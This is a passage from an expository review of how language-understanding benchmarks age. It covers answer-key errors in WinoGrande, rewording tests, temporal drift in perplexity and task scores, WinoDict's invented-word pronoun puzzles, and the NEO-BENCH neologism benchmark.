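The best of these scores leave little room for improvement. While translating the 1,767 test sentences into Estonian, Ojastu and colleagues found 89 that were ambiguous or had the wrong gold answer. A model that got every sound sentence right and guessed on the other 89 would score about 97.5%. Near the top of a test, mistakes in the answer key start to matter more than mistakes by the models. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports the same problem in a different kind of test, in which a model picks the dictionary meaning of a word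 in a sentence. After experts made their final corrections to the gold answers, the scores of large language models rose by 1.7 to 3.8 points, although the models' answers hadn't changed. Older systems trained specifically for the task gained less than a point.

Yet WinoGrande isn't saturated in the strict sense used earlier. Among the models Ojastu and colleagues tested, the best scored 10 points higher than the fifth-best, far more than chance would produce on 1,767 sentences. Part of the difference may come from the settings, since only some models could reason before answering.

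### WinoWhat: the same problems reworded

If a model answers based on a sentence's meaning, rewording the sentence shouldn't change the answer much. Gevers and colleagues tested this by rewriting WinoGrande's 1,267 development problems so that the blank came at the end. In one problem, a door opens louder than a window "because the ___ had less grease on its hinges". A rewritten version might end "because there was less grease on the hinges of the ___".

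Five language models proposed rewordings, and the researchers chose the best one for each problem and edited 433 of them by hand. They dropped 82 problems because the originals were faulty. Three annotators then looked at 100 of the new sentences, and all three accepted 85.

All ten models in the main comparison scored 6 to 12 points lower on the reworded problems. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fell from 78% to 70%. A mid-sized Gemma 2 model had the smallest drop, from 74% to 68%.

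Memorisation explains little of the drop on WinoGrande. Gevers and colleagues searched the public training data of two older model families, Pythia and Llama 1. They found no WinoGrande development problems in Pythia's data, yet its largest model still fell from 63% to 52% when the problems were reworded. In Llama 1's data they found 22, mostly quoted in academic papers. The models did not do significantly better on those 22, though a sample that small could hide a modest effect. Rewording also lowered most scores on a sample from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers had never been published. Memorisation may explain more of the drop on the original schemas, where the same Llama 2 model fell from 88% to 66% on a sample of 100.

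Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande overestimates models' ability to reason. But their experiment changed the scoring method as well as the wording. For the original sentences, they filled in each option and checked which one made the rest of the sentence more probable. In the reworded sentences, nothing followed the option, so they compared the probabilities of the two options themselves. A model may assign "door" a higher probability than "window" just because "door" is a more common word. The older method avoids this problem because it scores the same words both times. Gevers and colleagues prefer the new method and suggest that it partly explains the drop. They also asked annotators whether the new sentences were grammatical, but not whether the answers were still obvious, so there is no human score to compare with.

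The ten models also all date from 2024 or earlier, so the best models of 2026 may not lose as much.

Scores fell by 6 to 12 points on the reworded sentences, even though these contain no new words, objects or customs. A researcher who sees a similar drop on new sentences about current life therefore can't attribute it to language change without first testing the effect of rewording alone.

### Have the sentences aged?

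The published collection contains 150 schemas, most of them written between 2010 and 2012. In this author's reading of all 150, six contain something that dates them, though another reader might count differently. Two mention things that are no longer current: a "gameboy", and the Loebner competition, in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people. The other four use the dated job titles "councilmen", "firemen", "actress" and "governess". A stricter reader might also count the schema in which someone shelters a printed newspaper from the rain.

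All six still have the same answers today. In one, Bill passes the gameboy to John because "his turn" was either over or next. A reader who has never heard of a gameboy can still tell whose turn it was. The governess schema is adapted from Jane Austen's *Emma*, so its situation was already about two centuries old when Levesque and colleagues used it.

Human scores also suggest that such sentences last. Two people who answered the Estonian version in 2025 scored 95% and 92%, close to the 94% reported for the English original in 2019. The comparison is imperfect because the translators had repaired the faulty sentences and both people worked on the project. A direct test would give the original English schemas to a new group of readers, but nobody seems to have done this recently.

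Translation also gives a rough idea of how many sentences depend on local knowledge, the kind most likely to change with time as well as place. Ojastu and colleagues adapted 53 of the 1,767 sentences, or 3%, to Estonian life. In some, the local detail, such as the name of a video game, didn't affect the answer. In others, the answer depended on it. For example, a sentence about whether a city dweller or someone in the desert would expect a cactus in the yard became one about junipers on Estonian islands. The share can be much higher for places less like the United States. Ojastu and colleagues cite a study of 11 African languages in which about a fifth of the translated problems were judged culturally inappropriate.

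The durability of the original schemas says little about language tests in general, because the rules favoured sentences that would last. Levesque and colleagues wanted simple vocabulary that, ideally, even a child could handle, and many of the schemas are about size, weight, position or ordinary motives. They knew that a single unfamiliar word could spoil an item. They gave the example of a ball crashing through a table made of styrofoam, which is obvious only to people who know what styrofoam is. (WinoDict, a later test, puts an invented word in that position on purpose.)

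The schemas did stop being valid in one way. Whether a schema is Google-proof depends on the text Google searches, and Kocijan and colleagues point out that this text is always changing. Once the answers were online, some schemas that had met the fifth condition no longer did. This happened because the answers were published, and it would have happened even if English had not changed.

By the same reading, none of the 150 schemas mentions a text message, an app or a smartphone, and none uses "they" for a single named person, which has become much more common since 2012. A model could misread every sentence like "Alex told the neighbours that they had won", where "they" means Alex, and still score 100%. This is input shift, though the schemas can't show whether current models do misread such sentences.

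The score still has some meaning. Small models still do little better than guessing on WinoGrande, which shows a weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93.7% on the Estonian translation, only a point below its English score. The Estonian sentences were new, so it can't have memorised them, and it evidently can work out what the pronouns refer to. But a high score no longer supports the claim that made the test famous, that a program able to do this must have common sense. That claim failed because of how models learned to answer, and changes in English played no visible part.

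*WinoGrande* concluded that researchers should stop building tests to last for years and let them evolve with the models, as EvoGrad later did. The need has since become more pressing. The leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. By November, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, an increase that did not involve any change in language.

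## Experiments that test models on text newer than their training data

A Winograd schema written in 2012 can't show how well a model handles the English of 2026. To measure how well models handle newer text, researchers train a model on text up to a certain date and test it on later text. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2021 and 2022 and used models much smaller than current ones.

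### Perplexity

A language model reads a text one word at a time (strictly, one piece of a word at a time) and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Perplexity measures how well those probabilities fit the words that actually follow. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word i | all the words before it)).

Suppose a model gave the words of a three-word text probabilities of 50%, 10% and 2%. Their product is 0.001, and its cube root, a kind of average of the three, is 0.1. The perplexity is 1/0.1 = 10, the same as if each word had been one of ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every word a probability of 100% would have a perplexity of 1.

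Researchers can calculate perplexity without gold answers, so they can test a model on any text the day it appears. They also use perplexity to estimate a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) does this by comparing a model's perplexity on versions of the same data from different months and picking the month with the lowest relative perplexity. But perplexity doesn't measure understanding directly, because a model can give a new minister's name a very low probability and still interpret the sentence correctly.

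### *Mind the Gap*

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained models on news articles and scientific abstracts published up to September 2017. They tested each model on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, a thousand per month.

Comparing a model's perplexity on January articles with its perplexity on December articles would have been misleading, because some months have longer articles, which raise perplexity. So the researchers also trained a control model of the same design on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019 that was not in the test set. They then tested both models on the same documents, and the difference in perplexity shows how much the older training data worsened the results.

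| Test text | Control model | Older model | Increase | Control's training text from 2018–19 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| News, smaller collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

In the first row, the average probability that the model gave to the right word fell from about 4.7% to 4.5%. Lazaridou and colleagues attributed the larger gaps in the other two rows to how much recent text the control model had, which the last column shows. The 16% gap therefore partly reflects that amount and doesn't measure how fast English changes.

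The gap widened as the months passed. The researchers found the same pattern for earlier test years, German news, and training data that ended as early as 2012.

The older model's predictions worsened fastest for names and numbers, such as "Bolsonaro" and "Khashoggi", but common nouns accounted for most of the overall trend because there are so many of them. Politics and sport changed faster than lifestyle topics. Lazaridou and colleagues also picked out 287 words that were frequent in the test documents and either absent from the training data or at least five times rarer there, including "Novichok". The older model's perplexity on these was 110, compared with 22 on all words. This comparison exaggerates the effect of time, because the researchers chose the words for being rare in the training data, and rare words are always hard to predict. (Later tests ask whether models understand such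 words, which is a different question.)

The model predicted a new word much better once the article had already used it. Perplexity was 695 at the first use and 76 at the second, when the first was still within the text the model could take into account. Current models can take in far longer texts, so earlier uses should help them more often.

A model with 60% more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had lower perplexity overall, but its disadvantage grew just as fast, and by late 2019 the smaller control model was beating it. But a 60% increase is a modest test of whether size helps, because developers have since made models hundreds of times larger.

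Higher perplexity didn't always mean more wrong answers. Models were much less accurate on questions such as "Who was prime minister of Canada in June 2019?" when their training data ended years earlier. But when Lazaridou and colleagues supplied a 2009 news article with each question, a model trained on news up to the end of 2008 scored exactly the same as one trained up to the end of 2009. The two models' training data ended only a year apart, so the result doesn't rule out a slower decline.

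### Which tasks suffered

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues measured the effect on eight practical tasks. They further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on labelled examples from one period and tested it on examples from another. They reported most results as F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed labels and wrong ones.

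The largest loss was in guessing a US politician's party from a single tweet, at 7.7 points for each year between the training and test data. The loss was 5.5 points per time period for guessing which of three outlets had published an article, and only about 1 point for classifying names in tweets. For predicting the star rating of a restaurant review, the loss was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The topics of politicians' tweets evidently changed much faster than the wording of restaurant reviews.

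Scores on the party task can also fall for reasons other than changes in language. A model trained on tweets from 2015 scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020, compared with 78.0 for a model trained on tweets from 2020. But Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A model that had learned to guess "Republican" when in doubt would have lost points even if nobody's wording had changed.

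Luu and colleagues then tried to bring the older models up to date by training them further on unlabelled text from the test year, which is easy to collect. This raised the score on the party task from 48.4 to 50.8, recovering only a small part of the 30 points lost. New labelled examples helped far more. On a task about scientific terms, further training on recent papers raised the score from 57.2 to 66.8, but further training on papers from 1980–1999 raised it to 66.4. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from training on scientific papers, whatever their date.

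When Lazaridou and colleagues kept training their model on each new unlabelled document, its perplexity on scientific abstracts fell from 23.07 to 20.98, below that of the control model. On the smaller news collection, it fell only from 22.45 to 22.17. In both cases, the updated model became worse at predicting older text.

### Getting worse, or missing an improvement?

In 2022, Agarwal and Nenkova, in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, objected that most earlier studies could not show that models get worse. Let S(i, j) be the score of a model trained on data from period i and tested on data from period j. Two different comparisons are possible:

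- Deterioration is the change in one model's score as the test data gets newer: S(old, late) − S(old, early).
- The missed benefit is what newer training data would have added on the same test data: S(new, late) − S(old, late).

Luu and colleagues kept the test period fixed and varied the training period, so they measured how much a model gains from training on data closer in time to the test data. A model trained on older data can miss this gain without getting any worse on newer text.

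Agarwal and Nenkova measured both, on four tasks in which the right answer doesn't depend on the date. These are their results for RoBERTa, the model that had reached 90% on the Winograd schemas in 2019:

| Task and years | Oldest training data, next period | Oldest training data, last period | Newest training data, last period |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
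| Restoring capital letters in news, 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Sentiment of product reviews, 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Topic of news articles, 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

The old model got better on two tasks and worse on two, and only the decline on news topics was statistically reliable. Newer training data helped on all four.

The objection is correct about the definitions, but deterioration is also a flawed measure, because later test data may be easier. In the first row, all four models that Agarwal and Nenkova tested on tweets from both 2018 and 2019 scored about 10 points higher on the 2019 tweets, whichever year their training data came from. The 2019 tweets were evidently easier, so the oldest model's rise from 67.5 to 77.8 doesn't show that it aged well. The missed benefit avoids this problem because both models are tested on the same data. It ranges from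 1.2 points for capital letters to 8.4 for news topics. The training sets for news topics were 12 years apart, so even the largest loss is about 0.7 points a year.

Pre-training, the general training on large amounts of text that a model gets before it learns a particular task, may partly explain these small losses. Models without it deteriorated badly. On names in tweets, one such model's score fell from 21.8 to 10.1. But RoBERTa's pre-training data included text from up to 2019, so the table doesn't show how it would handle language newer than all of its training data. Agarwal and Nenkova argue that this overlap in time made little difference, since an older system whose data ended by 2014 didn't consistently deteriorate on the tweets either.

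They also found that larger models usually deteriorated less, which seems to conflict with *Mind the Gap*. But the two studies measured different things, and greater size may help a model label a tweet correctly without helping it predict next year's names. In a later study of factual questions, *When Benchmarks Age*, larger models in one family also agreed more often with current answers than with outdated gold answers.

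### Larger and newer models

More recent experiments confirm that models have higher perplexity on text newer than their training data. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models from scratch with data cutoffs roughly two years apart and tested each one on the months after its cutoff. For models with one billion parameters, perplexity was on average 17% higher than that of a model trained on data up to July 2024. For models with three billion, it was 18% higher, so tripling the size didn't narrow the gap. The gap was smaller on news sites (about 11%) and Wikipedia (about 7%).

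Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained separate models on single years of web text, starting in 2013, and tested each on all the other years. Predictions worsened steadily as the gap between training and test years grew, and more so when the test text was the newer of the two. The researchers point out that some of the change comes from how the text was collected rather than how people write. In 2017 the organisation that collects the pages greatly expanded the range of websites it covered, and the measures of change jumped.

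Outsiders can't retrain the leading commercial models on older data, so studies compare these models' accuracy on questions from before and after their training cutoffs. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), which generated questions from daily news, found that the accuracy of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell faster soon after their cutoffs. Unlike the models in *Mind the Gap*, most of the models it tested did worse on newer questions even when given the article containing the answer. Missing facts can't easily explain that result, and the paper suggests outdated knowledge of language as a second cause.

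Other studies found no sudden drop in accuracy at the training cutoff. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models including GPT-5 were less accurate on newer medical guidelines, but their accuracy fell roughly linearly, starting well before the cutoff. This may be because the web contains less discussion of recent guidelines than of older ones.

The way researchers write the questions also affects the results. *Test of Time* (2025) compared two kinds of question based on the same scientific papers. Accuracy fell visibly after the training cutoff when the questions were sentences copied from the papers with something left out, but not when they were multi-step problems that a language model had written from the papers. A model may have memorised the copied sentences during training, so its accuracy can drop after the cutoff because it hasn't seen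 the newer papers, even if the language hasn't changed.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) cites experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which newer models were more capable than older ones but often lost accuracy faster on material from after their release.

### *Natural Context Drift*: the same passages after people edited them

In the studies so far, new text usually brings new facts and topics with it. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, tried to keep the question and answer the same while the wording around them changed. They used six reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. Some ask for a phrase from the passage or a yes or no, and others require the reader to explain a cause or combine several passages. The eight models, none with more than 13 billion parameters, all had public training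 data. The procedure was as follows:

1. Search Wikipedia's edit history for other versions of each passage. If the answer is a phrase from the passage, keep only versions that still contain it.
2. Ask the model each question without the passage, and drop the questions it gets right.
3. Measure how similar each edited passage is to the closest text that the model saw in training under the same article title. A score near 1 means that the two are almost the same in meaning.
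4. Sort the passages into ten groups by similarity and calculate the model's accuracy in each.

Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one version of OLMo 2 got 71.1% right in the most similar group and 12.5% in the least similar. In linear fits to the OLMo models' results, accuracy fell by an average of 6.7 points on BoolQ for every 0.1 drop in similarity, but by only 2.4 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining passages. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. Doctoral students answered questions from four of the six tests, and their accuracy didn't consistently fall, so the edits probably hadn't made the questions unanswerable.

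The second step of the procedure explains how the model could score 12.5% on yes-or-no questions, far worse than guessing. Wu and colleagues dropped the BoolQ questions that the model had answered correctly without the passage, about 49% of them. Its first answer to each remaining question was wrong, so a model that ignored the passage and repeated that answer would score 0. The low score suggests that the model made little use of unfamiliar passages, which is still a failure of reading.

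The experiment also sorts passages by their similarity to the training text, not by date. A passage can be unlike that text because someone rewrote it last year, or because the training data never included a close match. Most edits to an encyclopedia don't introduce new words or meanings, and rewording alone lowered scores on WinoGrande, so the drop here may have much the same cause. The abstract of the published version concludes only that changing text "may pose a significant challenge" to fully open-source models, which don't include the strongest models.

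### Why a fixed test doesn't detect this

All these researchers could detect a model getting worse over time because they had text from several dates or in several versions. On a fixed test, a model that nobody retrains will score the same in 2026 as in 2020, apart from random variation in its answers, even if it has become much worse at reading what people now write.

Scores on fixed tests can change little even when a model is trained on much newer text. Li and colleagues also gave their models 22 standard tests, including HellaSwag. A model trained only on web pages from May 2013 averaged 48.5, and one trained on pages from the whole period up to July 2024 averaged 50.6. Even this 2.1-point difference may not be due to newer data, because the second model had also trained on twice as much text. The eleven years of newer pages made a clear difference to perplexity, but a developer who relied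 on the standard tests would see little reason to update the model.

A fixed test can also rank two models in the wrong order, as in the invented example at the start. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024) reports a real case with two small models of different designs. One had slightly lower perplexity on a standard test set that matched the training data, but the other did better on web pages from early 2024. The newer pages also came from a different collection, so their date may not be the only reason for the reversal.

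Thomas and colleagues tested whether a model's recent scores predict its next score better than older ones do. They used 12 tests whose items have dates, such as patents by year, and scored 19 versions of openly available models separately on each period. They then predicted each model's score for the following year. The average error was about a third lower when they used only the latest year's score than when they used the average of all earlier years, which is roughly what a benchmark does when it pools items of different ages.

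Newer items weren't always harder. Two versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026, scored higher on questions about later news articles but lower at matching citations in later scientific papers. The news articles ran only to 2020, so those questions don't test how the models handle language from after their training. Most of the 12 tests also cover specialist material, such as court rulings, medical abstracts and software flaws, and none tests common sense. Scores on commonsense tests may therefore go out of date more slowly.

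## WinoDict: pronoun puzzles that turn on an invented word

WinoDict tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to when the answer depends on a word that is new to it, a narrower task than predicting newer text.

Novel ambiguity occurs when a new word, or a new sense of an existing word, makes a sentence ambiguous or changes what its pronoun refers to. An example is "The fisherman ignored the tourist because he was trolling." When trolling only meant dragging a line behind a boat, "he" referred to the fisherman, who was busy. Now that it also means provoking people on purpose, "he" could be the tourist.

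A test written before the change can't include it. An old test might contain the fisherman sentence, but its gold answer would be only the fisherman, so this would be a case of answer shift. If the word is new, nobody could have written the sentence before the change.

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) distinguish world ambiguity, which covers all the valid readings of a question, from model ambiguity, which covers only the readings that a particular model knows and can answer. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 one. A model whose training data ended in 2015 would know only the first answer. The question became ambiguous when the second film came out, though the model hadn't changed. A new word sense can make a question ambiguous in the same way.

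### How WinoDict works

Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *WinoDict*, wanted to test how well models learn new words from the prompt. Real new words are awkward for this purpose because it is hard to know which ones a model has already seen, so the researchers invented their own. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Take pairs of sentences from the Winograd Schema Challenge and WinoGrande, and drop any sentence that has lost its partner.
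2. Find the word that differs between the two sentences. If the difference is longer than one word, drop the pair.
3. Look up that word's meaning in WordNet, an electronic dictionary.
4. Build an invented word from letter sequences that occur in English, and give it English-style endings.
5. Put the invented word into the sentence, supply the meaning, and see which noun phrase the model picks.

This produced 496 items, 180 from the original schemas and 316 from WinoGrande. One pair uses Winograd's own example, in which the councilmen refuse the demonstrators a permit "because they ___ violence":

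| | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original word | feared | advocated |
| Invented word | plested | sparned |
| Meaning supplied | to be scared of something or want to avoid it | to support something publicly |
| "They" refers to | the councilmen | the demonstrators |

The model's choice was whichever noun phrase made the rest of the text more probable, as in the older way of scoring WinoGrande. In WinoDict, the rest of the text included the invented word's definition, which came after the sentence.

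### The scores from 2022

Eisenschlos and colleagues tested several sizes of GPT-3 and of PaLM, a Google model. These are the percentages of right answers when the prompt also contained five worked examples (the people had none):

| | Schemas, invented word | Schemas, original word | WinoGrande, invented word | WinoGrande, original word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 59.1 | 87.2 | 52.4 | 67.4 |
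| PaLM, 62 billion | 70.3 | 92.2 | 59.7 | 78.2 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 78.6 | 95.6 | 68.5 | 85.8 |
| Largest GPT-3 | 72.9 | 91.1 | 61.3 | 72.5 |
| People | 91.7 | 96.5 | 83.3 | 94.0 |

Larger models did better. On the schemas, the smallest PaLM lost 28 points when the deciding word was invented, and the largest lost 17. Eisenschlos and colleagues describe a consistent gap of at least 18 points, which slightly overstates their results. The largest GPT-3 lost only 11 points on the WinoGrande items.

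People's scores fell too, by about 5 points on the schemas and 11 on WinoGrande. The comparison is rough because the scores for invented words come from ten volunteers who saw 15 sentences each, while the scores for the original words come from an earlier study. Still, some of the models' drop is probably due to the items being awkward for anyone.

In a control test without any definition, the largest PaLM scored 52% on both sets, about the same as guessing, so the other words in the sentence didn't give the answer away, whereas they sometimes had for RoBERTa on the original schemas. When the prompt gave a familiar synonym instead of a definition, the scores rose to 88.4% and 78.2%, so much of the difficulty lay in working out the definition. The longest definitions also caused the most errors.

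The unusual format caused some of the drop in score. When the researchers kept the original word but put its definition in front of the sentence, PaLM's score on the schemas fell from 95.6% to 85.5%. With an invented word and the definition in the same place, the score was 72.2%, so about 10 of the 23 points lost in this format were not due to the word being new.

In another condition, a familiar word got the new meaning. This is the closest WinoDict comes to a semantic neologism, and it was harder for PaLM, which scored 75.6% on the schemas and 60.4% on WinoGrande, compared with 78.6% and 68.5% for invented words. The old meaning seems to have interfered with the new one.

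### Following a definition in 2026

PaLM and GPT-3 are long out of date, and there seem to be no published WinoDict scores for today's leading models. The nearest later result is in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), which used 1,244 human-written items where the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%. These items are simpler than pronoun puzzles, but the best models now rarely fail to apply a stated definition.

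A word's old meaning can still influence a model that gets the answer right. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave 11 small open models prompts that defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a related word. Control prompts gave the same definition to a neutral word such as "class". One model gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital", so it would have answered correctly, but in the control the ratio was about 19 million. On average, each of the 11 models showed some interference from the old meaning.

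### What the design leaves out

A model can't have memorised the meanings of WinoDict's new words, because the words didn't exist before the test was made. They are also easy to replace. WinoDict used five sets of words, and anyone can generate another if those leak into training data.

But the sentences around the invented words are old, and many are online. A model that had memorised the councilmen sentence could match "scared of" with "feared" and recall the answer. Eisenschlos and colleagues recognised that a model could also turn the definition back into the English word it came from. To check, they wrote 20 items around meanings that have no single English word, such as wearing a piece of clothing for the first time (*estrenar* in Spanish). PaLM scored 76%, roughly in line with the main results, though each of the 20 items counts for five percentage points.

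WinoDict also supplies an explicit definition, whereas people usually have to work out a new sense from sentences that use it. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, compared these two ways of introducing a new sense on 870 word pairs, using one older model, Qwen2.5-14B. After an instruction to read one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", the average probability of the substitute word in a fitting sentence rose from 0% to 59%. A single sentence that used the word in the new way, such as "The letter eats crumbs", had almost no effect. A person who read that sentence would probably suspect a mistake, so the result isn't necessarily a failure.

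A single example sentence helps more when the word itself is unfamiliar. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 13 commercial models on real Korean words that appeared after each model's knowledge cutoff. On average, the models correctly defined 11% of the words without context and 31% after seeing each one in a sentence.

Training can improve this skill. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a version of Llama 3 trained to learn words from examples. In one example, a placeholder replaces "revitalizes" in a sentence about what food does to a patient. The trained model defined the missing word as making something more intense or strong, while the ordinary version answered "a type of food".

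A real new sense also has to coexist with the old one, as the online sense of "troll" does with the fishing sense. In WinoDict the supplied meaning is always the right one, so a model could forget the old meaning entirely without lowering its score.

In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) tested whether models switch between a word's old and new meanings when translating from Mandarin into English. For example, a prompt stated that the Mandarin word for "programmer" meant "apple", and the sentence to translate was about either employment or ripeness. Across nine models, 86% of translations used the new meaning when the sentence suited it, but 64% also used it when the sentence suited the old meaning.

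Not all of those are clearly errors, because most of the prompts stated flatly what the word meant. But seven of the nine models used the new meaning more than half the time even when instructed to ignore it. Changing "means" to "may mean" reduced the 64% to 39%, so the models' answers depended partly on the wording. Most models in these experiments used a supplied meaning too readily, whereas the difficulty in 2022 was getting models to use one.

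Without definitions, common words used with a special meaning cause more errors than invented words. In a separate set of questions about two invented workplaces with their own jargon, Wu and Xiao withheld the definitions. GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of the questions wrong when the jargon was a common word with a special meaning, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words in their usual sense. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model drafted the answer key, and when two other models checked 20 of the answers, they supported only 18.

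The errors were also hard to spot. An older DeepSeek model often repeated the same wrong answer, and its stated confidence on the redefined common words was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Do models notice a second reading?

Every WinoDict item has one right answer, so the test can't show whether a model can recognize that a sentence has two readings. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) describes its benchmark as the first to test this ability, and reports that the task was extremely hard for the models of the time.

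Pronouns remained difficult for language models in 2025. In "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him", "him" could be either man. Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Correct-Detect*, tested models on 968 ambiguous sentences like this and 962 in which one reading is much more likely. The models could resolve the clearer sentences or detect the ambiguous ones, but could not do both well at once. Even in the clearer sentences, people said the pronoun "definitely" referred to the expected person only 51% of the time.

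A model may recognise an ambiguity and still not mention it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Most of the models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous. But they almost always answered when given only the question, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. The ten were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may behave differently.

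Smaller models often fail to recognize ambiguity even when asked about it directly. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen models did little better than chance at judging whether short Chinese sentences were ambiguous, though reasoning step by step usually helped.

A model that answers wrongly may still contain the relevant information. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small models, and it distinguished ambiguous sentences from clear ones with over 90% accuracy. But the classifier was trained on 142 variations of one sentence, about a man who saw a woman with a telescope, so it may have learned which objects people can see through rather than how to detect ambiguity.

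None of these tests was designed to use ambiguities that arose after the models' training. Su and Cardie took their questions from AmbigQA, a 2020 collection. Tang and colleagues also used it, as did *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (November 2026), a test that lets models ask the user questions. Mo and colleagues created thousands of new sentences, but based them on 18 grammatical patterns that a linguist had catalogued by 1995. Karamolegkou and colleagues started from textbook examples and older datasets.

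Much of the difficulty is in working out when a word became ambiguous. Researchers can search for a new word's first appearance, but an old word looks the same after it gains a new sense. Kim and colleagues left such words out of their Korean test because it is hard to tell when a new sense became conventional.

The closest substitute is a second experiment by Wu, Court and Elsner, in which the new meaning came from the same category as the old one, so both fitted the sentence. The models gave both translations in only 0.3% of their responses. But the prompts hadn't asked for alternatives, and the models might have found both readings if asked.

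## NEO-BENCH and KoNeoBench: words that appeared after 2020

WinoDict uses invented words, so a model could learn them only from the prompt. Real new words spread gradually, and a particular one may have appeared in a model's training data thousands of times, a few times or never. Two benchmarks collect real new words: NEO-BENCH covers English words that caught on around 2020 to 2023, and KoNeoBench covers Korean words from 2020 to 2024.

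Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024), who built NEO-BENCH and describe it in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms*, divide neologisms into three kinds:

- Lexical neologisms are words for new concepts, such as "long covid".
- Morphological neologisms combine existing parts, as in "doomscrolling", which means spending too long reading bad news online.
- Semantic neologisms are existing words with a new meaning. Drivers of electric cars use "ice", from "internal combustion engine", for a petrol or diesel car that takes up a charging bay.

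All three cause input shift, and semantic neologisms can also cause answer shift. For example, the sentence "Ice was blocking the charger" used to have one likely reading and now has two.

### How NEO-BENCH found its words

To find single words, Zheng and colleagues counted how often words appeared in Reddit posts from late 2021 and early 2022. They kept the uncommon ones and removed misspellings and names, which left 74,542 candidates. They then looked up each candidate in Google Trends, which records how often people search for a word, and discarded the 87% whose search history didn't look like that of a new word. Finally, they read through the remaining 9,590 and kept 1,005.

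Phrases needed a different method, so the researchers searched for headlines that explain a new term, such as "___: What is it?", and extracted another 1,100 neologisms from the results. The last 400 came from a list of slang dictionary entries and a Twitter account that posts words when the *New York Times* first prints them.

The collection contains 2,505 neologisms but probably misses many others. When the researchers tested the search-history filter on 100 neologisms they had picked by hand, it kept only about 55. Most of the collection comes from American and British English.

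NEO-BENCH uses samples of these words in four tasks:

1. Translate 240 English sentences, each containing a neologism, into Chinese.
2. Fill the blank in 750 short passages, choosing from six options.
3. Define 750 neologisms without any context.
4. Fill the blank in 422 passages with the neologism, with a familiar alternative and with each of 5,000 common words, then rank all the versions by perplexity.

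On the fourth task, the neologism ranked 463rd on average and the familiar alternative 45th, so the new words were much less predictable for the models. The second task is harder to interpret because one of the wrong options was always a familiar word that also made sense in the passage, and someone who prefers that word hasn't necessarily misunderstood the passage. Models chose it 28% of the time on average. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study but now long outdated, chose the neologism in 80–87% of passages, depending on the kind of word, and defined 83.5% of the words correctly.

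### The same sentence with and without the new word

In a smaller experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of a new word more directly. They took 100 real sentences that each contained a neologism and made a second version of each, replacing the neologism with a familiar word that made sense in its place. Several systems translated both versions into Chinese, and people fluent in both languages judged the translations.

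GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Translate, Bing and DeepL correctly translated 34–47% of the original sentences and 67–73% of the versions with the familiar word. This gap of roughly 30 points is far larger than chance would produce with 100 sentences. The rest of each sentence stayed the same, so rewording can't explain the gap, though it might explain part of the drop on the rewritten WinoGrande problems.

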